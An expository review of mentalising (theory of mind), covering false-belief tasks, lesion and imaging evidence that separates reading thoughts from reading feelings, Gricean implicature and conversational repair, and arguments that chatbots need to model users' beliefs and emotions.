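# Mentalising in human-machine communication: whether AI systems can model what a user thinks and feels

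## What mentalising is and the two kinds of it

Mentalising, or theory of mind, is the ability to work out what someone knows, believes, wants, intends or feels. People do it all the time in conversation. Now that chatbots converse too, researchers ask whether machines can do it and whether they need to. Psychologists divide the ability into a cognitive kind, which concerns beliefs and intentions, and an affective kind, which concerns feelings.

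A short exchange can call for both. Suppose a student writes to a chatbot on a Wednesday night. She says that she has deleted her thesis folder and emptied the bin on her laptop, that the thesis is due on Friday, and that she has "ruined everything". She asks for help with an email to her supervisor requesting an extension. Earlier, she mentioned that the folder syncs to an online storage service, which keeps deleted files for thirty days. The chatbot answers that the thesis is very probably safe, explains how to restore it from the service's website, and offers to draft the email if that fails.

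To reach this reply by mentalising, the chatbot would first have to notice that the student believes something false. She presents the loss as a fact, and a system that took her request at face value would write a good email that she doesn't need. The chatbot would use cognitive mentalising to infer that she thinks the files are gone, doesn't know about the thirty days, and wants an extension only for that reason. It would use affective mentalising to infer that she is frightened and probably ashamed, which is why the reply should open with the good news and leave out any lecture on backups. The affective inference depends on the cognitive one here, because her fear comes from what she believes about her files rather than from their actual state.

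### Where the idea comes from

*Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024) presents the work of a panel of about 45 researchers who tried to agree on the field's vocabulary. It defines mentalising as the ability to attribute mental states, such as knowledge, intentions, emotions and perceptions, to oneself and others. Ninety per cent of the panel accepted that wording, and about two thirds already used "theory of mind" as a strict synonym. The paper recommends reserving "theory of mind" for one way of mentalising among several, the use of everyday knowledge about minds, such as the fact that they differ from person to person. It acknowledges that established usage makes this change difficult, and people still commonly use both terms for the same ability.

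The older name for mentalising, "theory of mind", comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that the animal "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because mental states have to be inferred rather than observed directly, and because these inferences can be used to predict what others will do.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tasks. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for instance because they hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars. The trainer froze each tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one showing a solution to the man's problem, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one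 problem, in which the man had to take cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

Premack and Woodruff held that Sarah had attributed a purpose to the man (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They could rule out simple matching of objects, since every object appeared in every scene. They could not yet rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she herself would do in the man's place. Another problem with tests of this sort is that the man in the cage was not mistaken about anything, so an animal that kept track of his goal and the real layout of the cage would do as well as one that kept track of his beliefs.

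### False beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

A test of whether children understand belief therefore needs a character with a false belief. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised such a test in 1983, and a simplified version from 1985, the Sally-Anne task, became the standard one. A child watches a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) reports that children above the age of four usually say the basket, where Sally wrongly believes it is. Younger children usually say the box, where it really is.

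The design matters because the child cannot answer correctly by saying where the marble really is. Braüner and colleagues, who analyse these tasks with formal logic, identify the key step as a "principle of inertia", which holds that a person's belief stays the same unless the person receives information to the contrary. Sally believed that the marble was in the basket and saw nothing to change her mind, so she still believes it. The student with the deleted thesis is in Sally's position, except that she missed a fact about a storage service rather than an event.

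The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a comparison, introduced by Debbie Zaitchik in 1990, that helps show whether children who fail the false-belief task have trouble with beliefs or with outdated information in general. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of a ball in a basket, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but it is not a mental state. A child who passes the photograph task but fails the belief task therefore has a problem with beliefs in particular.

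The Sally-Anne question concerns a first-order state, a belief about the world. A second-order state is a belief about somebody's mental state, and there is a version of the story for this too. It runs as before, except that Sally peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, and Anne does not notice. The experimenter now asks where Anne thinks that Sally will look. The reasoning goes as follows:

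1. At the start, Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.
2. Sally sees the move, so her own belief changes. She now knows that the marble is in the box.
3. Anne does not know that Sally saw anything, so Anne assumes that Sally's belief has stayed the same.
4. Anne therefore thinks that Sally will look in the basket.

Sally will in fact look in the box, so a child who considers only Sally's belief gets the answer wrong. In the third step, Anne reasons about Sally exactly as the child had to in the simpler story, and Braüner and colleagues show that the logical proof for the second-order task contains the whole proof for the first-order one. Children typically manage the harder version above the age of six. Some researchers think the delay arises merely because the longer story puts more load on memory and attention, while others, including Braüner and colleagues, think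 the child has to grasp something new, that one mental state can be about another.

A person can be right about the world and still make a second-order error, which is a mistake about what someone else believes. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015), in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*, retell a story that Perner and Wimmer first used in 1985. John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and then separate. Each later hears that the truck has moved to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. John therefore wrongly believes that Mary thinks the truck is still in the park, and he expects her to go there.

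The nesting can continue. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* (Gabriel, Oberger and colleagues, 2019) gives the third-order pattern as "X believes that Y assumes that Z intends". Premack and Woodruff estimate that humans grow uncomfortable at about four steps.

### Thoughts and feelings

Cognitive mentalising means inferring what someone knows, believes, wants or intends. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives everyday examples. When a woman searches through her purse, an onlooker infers that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is there. When a diner looks twice at the bill, an onlooker infers that he expected it to be lower.

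Affective mentalising means inferring what someone feels. The same double take might suggest that the diner is annoyed, or embarrassed in front of his guest. The evidence can be a face, a voice or a situation. The student's deadline and empty folder would suggest fear even if she had written without any emotion. People also hide what they feel, so an observer can't always read it from their faces. Understanding that someone can feel one thing and show another is the hardest step in the five-step sequence the encyclopedia describes for preschool children, harder than understanding a false belief.

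Orders apply to both kinds of mentalising, and one thought can mix the two kinds. Gabriel and colleagues use "X thinks that Y feels" as their pattern for the second order. If the student expects her supervisor to be angry, a chatbot that works this out has attributed to her a belief about another person's emotion. The definitions do not settle whether the two kinds are separate abilities or one ability with two sorts of content, so answering that question requires evidence from patients and brain imaging.

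### Inferring a feeling and sharing it

Affective mentalising is an inference, and a person can make it without feeling anything in response. A salesman may correctly infer that a customer is anxious about going uninsured, and use that anxiety, without feeling anxious himself.

Affective empathy differs because it requires a feeling of one's own. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) sets out four conditions: the empathiser is in an emotional state, the state resembles the other person's, it arises from observing or imagining what the other person feels, and the empathiser knows that the other person is its source. The student's flatmate is empathising if her own stomach tightens when she hears the news and she knows that she feels this because of the student.

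When every condition but the last is met, the result is emotional contagion. The flatmate becomes jumpy because her friend in the kitchen is jumpy, but she may not realise that this is the reason. *Susceptibility to positive versus negative emotional contagion* defines contagion as the passing of emotion from one person to another, and stresses that it is mostly automatic and unintentional. The flatmate does not need to form any view of what her friend feels, and *Empathy and compassion* reports that contagion is already present in infancy.

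Compassion is also a feeling, but it differs from what the sufferer feels. Singer describes it as feeling *for* someone, with concern or warmth and a wish to help, whereas empathy is feeling *with* them. A compassionate flatmate need not panic herself, but she is sorry that her friend is panicking and gets up to look for the files.

The literature does not keep to these distinctions, mainly because "empathy" has been used in different senses. Cerniglia, Bartolomeo and colleagues (2019) trace its changing meaning in *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing*. Until about the middle of the twentieth century, writers on empathy mostly meant a shared emotion. From the 1960s many of them meant an intellectual grasp of another person's condition, with no feeling required, and from the 1980s theorists built models that combined the two. The term "cognitive empathy" comes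 from this history. A 2026 study of school bullying, *Analysis of the Emotional Dynamics Associated with the Affective, Cognitive, and Behavioral*, uses it to mean understanding what another person feels or thinks without necessarily sharing the emotion. When applied to feelings, this is much the same as affective mentalising. Quesque and colleagues propose replacing the term with "mentalising".

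The adjectives can also confuse readers because their meanings vary. In "cognitive empathy", "cognitive" distinguishes inferring from feeling, while in "cognitive mentalising" it distinguishes inferences about beliefs from inferences about emotions. Working out that the student is frightened is therefore both cognitive empathy and affective mentalising, although the adjectives make these sound like opposites. "Affective" can also refer to sharing an emotion rather than inferring it. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* uses "affective component" of understanding others in this sense, as when someone grows sad while comforting a friend.

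Many disagreements about machines start here. Two people can agree on everything that a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it has empathy. One of them says that it has none, meaning that nothing in it is afraid when the student is afraid. The other says that it plainly has some, because it picked out her fear and answered in a way that suited it. Both could be right, since the first is talking about shared feeling and the second about inference. Chatbots add to the muddle when they produce sentences such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this", which is the language of compassion and would read the same whether or not there was any feeling behind it. Proof that a machine feels nothing would not settle whether it can tell what a user feels. (Whether a suitable answer is enough to credit it with even the inference is a dispute of its own.)

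### Language models and reasoning models

Today's chatbots are built around a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Developers train the network further on sample conversations and on scores for its answers, so that it responds like an assistant instead of merely continuing the text. To answer the student, the model takes in the conversation so far, picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. It can use her remark about the storage service because the remark is part of that text, but it has no access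 to her face or voice unless the system also handles images or sound. Developers do not have to write any rules about false beliefs or fear. The model learns how to handle them from its training, much of which uses text by and about people who held false beliefs and felt fear.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, often ones with checkable answers, and training makes the approaches that led to good answers more likely. Before replying to the student, such a model might write that she thinks the folder is gone, that she said earlier that it syncs, and that she can therefore probably get it back. Writing these steps allows more computation for each answer. It also gives the model a place to track who knows what, which ought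 to help with a story like the one about Anne and the keyhole. The same network generates the steps one token at a time, and they can leave out things that influenced the reply.

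## The evidence that reading thoughts and reading feelings are separate abilities

One way researchers test whether cognitive and affective mentalising are separate abilities is by comparing patients with injuries, or lesions, in different parts of the brain. If an injury leaves someone able to work out what others think but not what they feel, the two abilities probably rely on at least partly different brain mechanisms.

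Two of these places come up repeatedly. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. The temporoparietal junction is where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, a little above and behind the ear.

### Patients who miss an insult

*Impaired "affective theory of mind" is associated with right ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2005), by Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, compared 26 people with damage in the prefrontal cortex, 13 with damage further back and 13 healthy volunteers on three tasks. One was a second-order false-belief task, like the story of Anne and the keyhole. Another tested whether people understood irony, and the third whether they could spot a faux pas, a remark that unintentionally offends someone. Kosakowski and Saxe's *"Affective Theory of Mind" and the Function of the Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) illustrates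 irony with someone who sees an employee resting and says "Don't work too hard!", and a faux pas with someone who insults a person without knowing that the person can hear.

Patients with ventromedial damage did significantly worse than both comparison groups on irony and faux pas, but not on false beliefs. The deficit was most severe when the damage was on the right side. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobes, did not have this deficit.

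The ventromedial patients seemed able to follow beliefs about beliefs, but their failures on the other two tasks may not show that they had lost the ability to understand feelings. Kosakowski and Saxe point out that neither task measures the understanding of emotion directly and that both also require inferences about belief. To recognise the insult as a faux pas, a patient has to see that the speaker did not know who could hear and that the person who heard is hurt. Missing either point is enough to get the item wrong. To understand the irony, the listener has to realise that the speaker knows the employee is resting, and also pick up the annoyance or teasing in the remark. *The neuroanatomical basis of understanding sarcasm and its relationship to social cognition*, which compared 25 patients with prefrontal damage to two other groups, linked understanding sarcasm to both theory of mind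 and the ability to identify emotions.

Reviewers disagree on which kind of mentalising the faux pas task tests. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* classes it as the typical affective task, while *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors* lists it under belief attribution. One remedy is to ask, for each story, both what the speaker intended and how the other person felt. Healey and Grossman (2018), in *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking*, describe a study that did this with patients who had a form of frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. Patients at a mild stage did better than those at a moderate stage on the intention questions, but no better on the feeling questions. Patients with greater mental flexibility, measured with a card-sorting test, also scored higher on the intention questions, but not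 on the feeling questions.

Shamay-Tsoory's group also made more direct comparisons. In 2006 they found that patients with ventromedial damage explained story characters' mental states less well when the stories had more emotional content. *Dissociable prefrontal networks for cognitive and affective theory of mind* (Shamay-Tsoory and Aharon-Peretz, 2007) then compared the two kinds within the same tasks. One task the group has used with patients shows a cartoon face named Yoni surrounded by four smaller faces, each next to an object. Participants use the expressions and gaze directions to complete a sentence. A cognitive item might read "Yoni is thinking of the flower that … is thinking of", and an affective one "Yoni likes the fruit that … likes".

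In the 2007 study, healthy people made fewer errors on the affective items than on the cognitive ones, but patients with ventromedial damage did not show this pattern. Patients with ventromedial damage had the lowest affective scores, while those with extensive damage across the prefrontal cortex had the lowest cognitive scores. Shamay-Tsoory and Aharon-Peretz concluded that the two abilities are "partly dissociable".

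Some evidence also suggests that the patients did badly because they had lost ability rather than interest. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) let people choose, before each photograph of a refugee child, whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. Thirteen patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for patients with other damage and 37 per cent for healthy people. However, the groups were small, and a choice in a laboratory demands little of the person making it.

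### From a single to a double dissociation

When patients fail one test and pass another, the first test may simply be harder, so the result alone does not show that the tests measure separate abilities. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one group of patients fails test A and passes test B, while a group with damage elsewhere in the brain passes A and fails B. A difference in difficulty alone could not produce both patterns.

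The 2007 results count against difficulty as the whole explanation, because healthy people found the affective items easier. A double dissociation would also require patients who misread beliefs but still read feelings well. Samson and colleagues reported in 2004 that damage to the temporoparietal junction makes people worse at false-belief tasks. Kosakowski and Saxe write that this finding and the ventromedial findings together "hint at a double dissociation". The evidence is only a hint because it combines different patients and tests, and a belief deficit after temporoparietal damage does not show that the same patients read feelings normally.

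The evidence from patients with ventromedial damage is also weaker than it looks. In *Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2009), 11 patients with ventromedial damage did worse on second-order false-belief stories than both healthy people and patients with other lesions, which contradicts the 2005 result. Eight of the 11 had suffered head injuries, which can cause scattered damage that scans miss. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* raises this objection to much of the older work, and describes a patient with a well-defined injury to the medial prefrontal cortex who showed no deficit on any of several mentalising tasks.

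Much better evidence comes from Campanella, West and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind double dissociation*, who tested 105 patients shortly before and after surgery for brain tumours. The patients saw short, wordless comic strips and had to pick the right ending from three. The right ending depended on what a character intended in some strips, on what the character felt in others, and only on physical cause and effect in the rest, which served as a check on general reasoning. The strips showed no facial expressions, so patients had to infer the emotions from the situation, and all the pictures stayed in view, which kept the load on memory low. In the table, scores are in standard deviations, and zero is the score expected of a healthy person of the same age and education.

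| Main site of the tumour | Patients | Intentions | Emotions | Physical causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal or occipital lobe | 22 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.37 |
| Temporal lobe | 34 | −0.29 | −0.93 | −0.13 |
| Frontal lobe | 49 | −0.79 | −0.56 | −0.32 |

Patients with parietal or occipital tumours scored significantly below the norm only on intentions, and patients with temporal tumours only on emotions. Everyone took the same test, and the results show a double dissociation. More detailed lesion mapping linked the emotion deficit to the right temporal pole and the right amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. The result is weakened by the gap between emotions and intentions among the temporal patients, which just missed statistical significance.

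The frontal patients did poorly on all three conditions, and their scores on intentions and emotions correlated with their general ability to reason and switch attention. Campanella and colleagues found no frontal region that was especially important for emotions. Their study therefore supports the separation that Shamay-Tsoory's group proposed, but links it to different parts of the brain. It also tested intentions rather than false beliefs, and results for the two may differ.

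Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Ronchi and colleagues (2020), in *Deficits in cognitive and affective theory of mind*, did test false beliefs, giving 40 stroke patients 48 short stories, 12 each about beliefs, emotions, bodily pain and outdated photographs or maps. The last set has the same purpose as Zaitchik's Polaroid test. One patient, M.S., got every belief and photograph question right but only 8 of the 12 emotion questions. Among 40 patients, though, one or two such low scores would be expected by chance, and nobody showed a reliable deficit in beliefs alone. Another patient, V.T., whose damage included the left temporoparietal junction, got only 6 belief questions and 7 emotion questions right, but 11 photograph questions and all 12 pain questions. This pattern would be expected if reading beliefs and reading emotions relied partly on the same ability.

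The group analysis separated the two abilities more clearly. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues used scans of 92 healthy people to estimate which distant regions each stroke had probably disturbed. Poor scores on beliefs were associated with disturbance in the upper and outer prefrontal cortex, and poor scores on emotions with disturbance in the left anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. But no patient had actual damage at the key prefrontal points, so the finding about beliefs depends on the estimate. The analysis did not detect a link between scores on beliefs and the temporoparietal junction.

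These studies make it hard to maintain that mentalising is a single ability. They agree much less about where its parts are.

### Losing the feeling but keeping the inference

The 2009 study also addresses the difference between inferring a feeling and sharing it. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues tested the ventromedial patients and eight people with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, a strip on the side of the frontal lobe that is active both when people perform an action and when they watch someone else perform it. Everyone filled in an empathy questionnaire. Its cognitive scales include items on whether the person tries to imagine how things look to a friend, and its emotional scales cover concern for others and distress in tense situations.

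Patients with ventromedial damage rated themselves low on the cognitive scales. On the perspective-taking scale, which runs from −14 to 14, they averaged −2.5, compared with 5.1 for healthy people. Patients with inferior frontal damage scored normally on the cognitive scales but low on the emotional ones. They also did as well as healthy people on tests of second-order false beliefs, so a person can apparently lose much of their emotional response to others and still reason about what other people think.

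These data are less clear about whether such a person can still work out what others *feel*. The patients with inferior frontal damage had trouble not only with emotional empathy but also with choosing which of two words described the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes, even though this task requires inference. The ventromedial patients performed normally on it. Reading a feeling from an expression may therefore depend on different processes from working it out from a story. Dvash and Shamay-Tsoory (2014), in *Theory of Mind and Empathy as Multidimensional Constructs*, accordingly treat affective mentalising as part of cognitive empathy, separate from the emotional system.

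The questionnaire is a weak test of whether the two abilities are separate. It records what patients believe about themselves, and brain injury can distort those beliefs. The distress scale measures how uncomfortable people feel in an emergency, which falls well short of Singer's conditions for empathy. Perspective-taking scores correlated only weakly with performance on the false-belief stories (r = 0.20). Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues also quote other researchers' caution that a double dissociation shows only that two processes can be separated, and that they may still work together most of the time.

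### Why the two overlap in healthy brains

Brain imaging suggests that reading thoughts and reading feelings usually work together. Bodden, Kübler and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the neural correlates of affective and cognitive theory of mind*, scanned 30 healthy adults during the Yoni task. Participants got 92.5 per cent of the affective items and 90.3 per cent of the cognitive ones right. This difference was not significant, so difficulty is unlikely to explain what the scans showed. Both kinds of item activated areas of the temporal and parietal lobes more than control items about which toy a character *has*. The affective items also activated other regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) and the basal ganglia, which lie deep in the brain and help to control movement.

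Bodden and colleagues used the Yoni task to compare reading thoughts directly with reading feelings. Several brain regions were more active for feelings, and none was more active for thoughts. The regions more active for feelings included the temporoparietal junction. This does not fit a simple scheme in which that region deals with beliefs and the frontal lobes with emotions. However, the Yoni task is a limited test of mentalising, because no character in it holds a false belief and much of the answer is visible in a character's mouth or gaze.

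Larger collections of studies also show a mixture. Schurz and colleagues combined 188 imaging studies in a meta-analysis, which Campanella and colleagues describe in some detail. *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps*, a follow-up, explains the method. The researchers sorted the studies by type of task, computed an average activation map for each type, and let a clustering procedure group the maps that looked alike. Three groups came out:

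- A cognitive group, with the temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex among its regions, contained mostly tasks about beliefs and intentions.
- An affective group, which included the insula and the amygdala, contained tasks in which people saw emotional faces or injured bodies and sometimes had to empathise.
- A mixed group combined regions from both, and contained tasks in which people reasoned about what someone else felt.

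Affective mentalising, which means inferring what someone feels, belongs mainly in the mixed group. It involves much of the same processing as reasoning about beliefs, along with some that is additional. *Mentalising and depression* cites another meta-analysis with a similar result: the temporoparietal junction, the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and prefrontal areas were active for both kinds of mentalising.

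Scans can't show which of these regions a task needs. For that evidence, Healey and Grossman cite an experiment in which researchers used magnetic stimulation to briefly reduce activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of healthy men. The men got worse at the cognitive Yoni items but stayed as good at the affective ones.

The overlap makes sense because people often need to know what someone believes before they can tell what that person feels. Shamay-Tsoory's model, reproduced in *Social Cognition through the Lens of Cognitive and Clinical Neuroscience*, makes cognitive mentalising a prerequisite for affective mentalising. But Campanella's parietal patients came close to failing at thoughts while succeeding at feelings, which would be impossible if the prerequisite always held. The requirement probably varies with the situation. An onlooker can tell that a man facing a snarling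 dog is afraid without working out any belief that differs from the facts. To understand the student's fear in the deleted thesis example, however, the onlooker has to recognise her mistaken belief. The two abilities are therefore separable, but affective mentalising depends on cognitive mentalising whenever a feeling comes from a belief that the observer does not share.

### What the human pattern predicts for a machine

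In *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) argue that AI developers should draw on psychology and neuroscience research into human mentalising. How much of the evidence from patients developers can use depends on where each finding comes from.

Human brain anatomy doesn't imply that a language model, which has no temporoparietal junction, must handle beliefs in one part and feelings in another. Lesion studies can separate two abilities only when some of the tissue that supports them lies in different places. Training on text might produce the same arrangement in a model, a single mechanism for every kind of mental state, or a large collection of learned patterns that fits neither description. People can have one ability without the other, and a machine might too, so a model that does well on false beliefs still needs a separate test for emotions.

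The dependence of feelings on beliefs is more likely to carry over to machines, because it comes from the problem itself and not from the brain. Any system that wrongly assumes the student knows about the thirty days has reason to infer that she is calm. A machine's errors about beliefs should therefore cause errors about emotions in cases like hers, but do little harm where everyone involved knows the facts.

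This prediction could fail if a machine relies on word associations. The phrase "ruined everything" often appears near descriptions of fear and despair, so a model could name the student's fear from the phrase without registering that she is wrong about her files. To detect this, a test needs stories in which the wording and the facts suggest one emotion but the character's mistaken belief produces another.

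## What mentalising does in conversation and why machines are said to need it

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) is the standard philosophical account of how people mean more than they say. In one of its examples, a driver beside a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver will take him to mean that the garage is open and sells petrol, though he has said neither. Grice calls this unstated meaning an implicature. People use mentalising to work out implicatures and for several other purposes in conversation, and the case for building the ability into machines rests largely on these uses.

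### From the words to the meaning

Grice starts from the idea that talk is usually a joint effort, so people expect each remark to suit the purpose of the conversation at that point. He calls this the Cooperative Principle and sorts the more specific expectations, or maxims, into four groups:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
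- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A closed garage would be no use to a driver who has run out of petrol, so he infers that the passer-by thinks it may be open.

Speakers can also break a maxim so openly that the listener has to ask why. In Grice's example of irony, X has been a close friend of A's but has just betrayed one of A's secrets to a business rival. A says "X is a fine friend" to people who know what happened. A listener can work out the meaning as follows:

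1. Taken literally, A has praised X.
2. A knows about the betrayal, so A does not believe the praise.
3. A knows that the listeners also know, so A cannot expect them to believe it either.
4. Nothing suggests that A has stopped cooperating, so A must be trying to convey something else.
5. The most obvious related thought is the opposite one, that X is a bad friend.
6. A can expect the listeners to get this far and has done nothing to stop them, so this is what A means.

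The third step separates irony from a lie. If A wrongly thought that the listeners had heard nothing, A would be using the same words to cover up for X. Telling the two apart requires a second-order inference about what A thinks the listeners know. In a later lecture, Grice added that an ironic remark also expresses a feeling or judgement, such as indignation or contempt. A listener who infers only that "X is a bad friend" has therefore missed A's anger.

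Grice allows that a listener may grasp an implicature intuitively, without going through these steps one by one. He requires only that an argument could replace the intuition. His account describes what makes an interpretation correct and leaves open how a person or a machine reaches it.

The Rational Speech Acts framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one of three shapes, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue". Going by the word alone, a listener would give each blue shape a probability of one half. A listener who also considers why the speaker chose that word will favour the blue square, because "circle" would have identified the circle for certain, while no single word identifies the blue square. If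 speakers choose each word in proportion to the chance that a literal-minded listener would pick the right shape, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" one time in three, and a speaker who means the blue square says it one time in two. The probability of the blue square is then 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 60 per cent, even though "blue" describes both blue shapes equally well.

### Shared knowledge and repair

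These inferences only work if speaker and listener share some knowledge and can rely on each other to use it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this common ground and describe how people add to it as they talk. In one of their recorded examples, a man stumbles through a question about whether a woman and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. In their view, he had not succeeded in asking her anything until she understood him. A contribution to a conversation has two phases, in which one person presents some words and the other accepts them by giving evidence that they understood.

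Understanding is never perfect, so people settle for enough of it. Clark and Brennan's "grounding criterion" is met when both sides believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Someone taking down a reference number will repeat it back, while someone listening to gossip may only nod. Speakers look for this kind of positive evidence rather than just waiting for complaints. A reply that fits the question is good evidence, and one that doesn't fit exposes a misunderstanding. When Groucho Marx tells Chico "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", Chico agrees and asks where, which shows that he hasn't recognised the remark as an introduction.

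When people misunderstand each other, they repair the misunderstanding. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared 12 languages from 8 families and found a common system in which the listener signals trouble and the speaker fixes the message. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* gives a classic list of these signals for English, from "huh?" through question words such as "who" and partial repeats to offering an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. The signals need different amounts of mentalising, because a listener only has to notice being lost to say "huh?" but has to guess what the speaker had in mind before offering an interpretation.

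Speakers can also rely on repair instead of guessing what a listener will understand. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that speakers often offer a simple description of an object and let the listener help improve it until both accept it. One speaker, trying to identify an abstract figure, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with the intonation of a question. He did not know whether his partner would see a skater in it, and asking was easier than working that out. Clark and Brennan explain this behaviour by the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people try to minimise their combined work.

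### Taking account of feelings

Feelings affect what people say and how they say it. In another of Grice's examples, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X an old bag. After an appalled silence, another guest remarks that the weather has been delightful. The remark is so plainly irrelevant that it implies the first guest has committed a gaffe and nobody should discuss it. The second guest has noticed the embarrassment in the room and found a gentler way to end it than an open reproach.

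The same ability helps people decide what to say first and what to leave out, such as a lecture on backups when replying to the student whose thesis was deleted. Langley and colleagues add that people benefit from feeling that others have understood their thoughts and emotions. That benefit depends on what the listener shows as well as what they infer.

### The case for building it into machines

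Machines that work among people have to anticipate them. This is the basis of the argument in *Knowing me, knowing you*, by Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020), who claim that machines need theory of mind to "smoothly share" environments that people built for themselves. Their main example is a self-driving car, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine that shares space with people must predict what they will do.
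2. Past movement is not enough to go on, because people change course for reasons of their own. Children walking to school may see an ice cream van and run across the road.
3. People foresee such things by considering what others want and can see.
4. Machines therefore need to understand people's goals and motives too.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, since a machine might predict people well by some other method. Cuzzolin and colleagues reply that methods based on pattern recognition had done badly. They cite work in which models of how people reason predicted better than models that relied on surface cues. They also mention a neural network that learned to pass a test like the Sally-Anne task, but needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby would have to see 175,000 labelled examples a day to learn in the same way.

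The most general argument that machines need mentalising rests on a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how rational the person is. A chess player who loses may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. Watching more games does not help, because both explanations fit every game.

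These replies leave a gap in the argument. The figure of 32 million concerns efficiency, and developers have since trained language models on far more data. The proof applies to human observers as much as to machines. It shows that an observer must make some assumptions about people, but a machine could get these from training on human writing or from a purpose-built model of the mind. Langley and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, still call the ability a "prerequisite" for integrating AI into society.

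The engineer Rosalind Picard argued in her 1997 book *Affective Computing* that computers must be able to recognise emotion to interact naturally with people, because emotion is part of how people communicate and make decisions. One of her examples is a computer that teaches the piano. A good human teacher notices whether a pupil is interested or frustrated and changes the lesson, but a program that detects only wrong notes cannot distinguish a pupil who finds the piece too hard from one who finds it dull. Picard treated recognising emotions and having them as separate abilities, so this part of her argument does not require the machine to feel anything.

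Research on how people treat computers supports part of her case. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) describes Clifford Nass and his colleagues' finding that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, which is different from believing that the computer is like a person. A user may therefore resent a machine that ignores obvious frustration. But this doesn't show that the machine must infer the frustration, since a stock apology after every error might meet the same expectation.

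### Mutual theory of mind

The user also has to understand the machine. Wang, Saha and colleagues say in *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction* (2021) that users expect a great deal of chatbots, run into frequent breakdowns and give up. Users have to discover by trial and error what a chatbot can do, and the chatbot does nothing to correct their impression of it. Under "mutual theory of mind", each side would model the other and revise its model as they talk.

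*Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2022) divides the process into three stages. Suppose the student does need the email to her supervisor. In the first stage, the chatbot forms a view of what she wants and writes a stiff, formal email. In the second, she infers from the email that the chatbot assumed her supervisor was a stranger, and that she has to mention how well they know each other. In the third, she explains that they are on first-name terms, and the chatbot revises its view. Wang and Goel stress that the chatbot should also make this revision clear to her, so that her idea of the chatbot stays accurate.

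The models that the user and the AI need of each other are nested, as in second-order mentalising. In *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2024) include among the requirements that the user understands what the AI knows about her, and that the AI represents what she believes about it. They explore the idea through invented stories. Things go wrong in two of them, including one where a person deals with several bots that hold different models of him and pass on incomplete information. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) addresses the user's understanding of the AI, and proposes systems that use their model of a person to help that person understand the AI.

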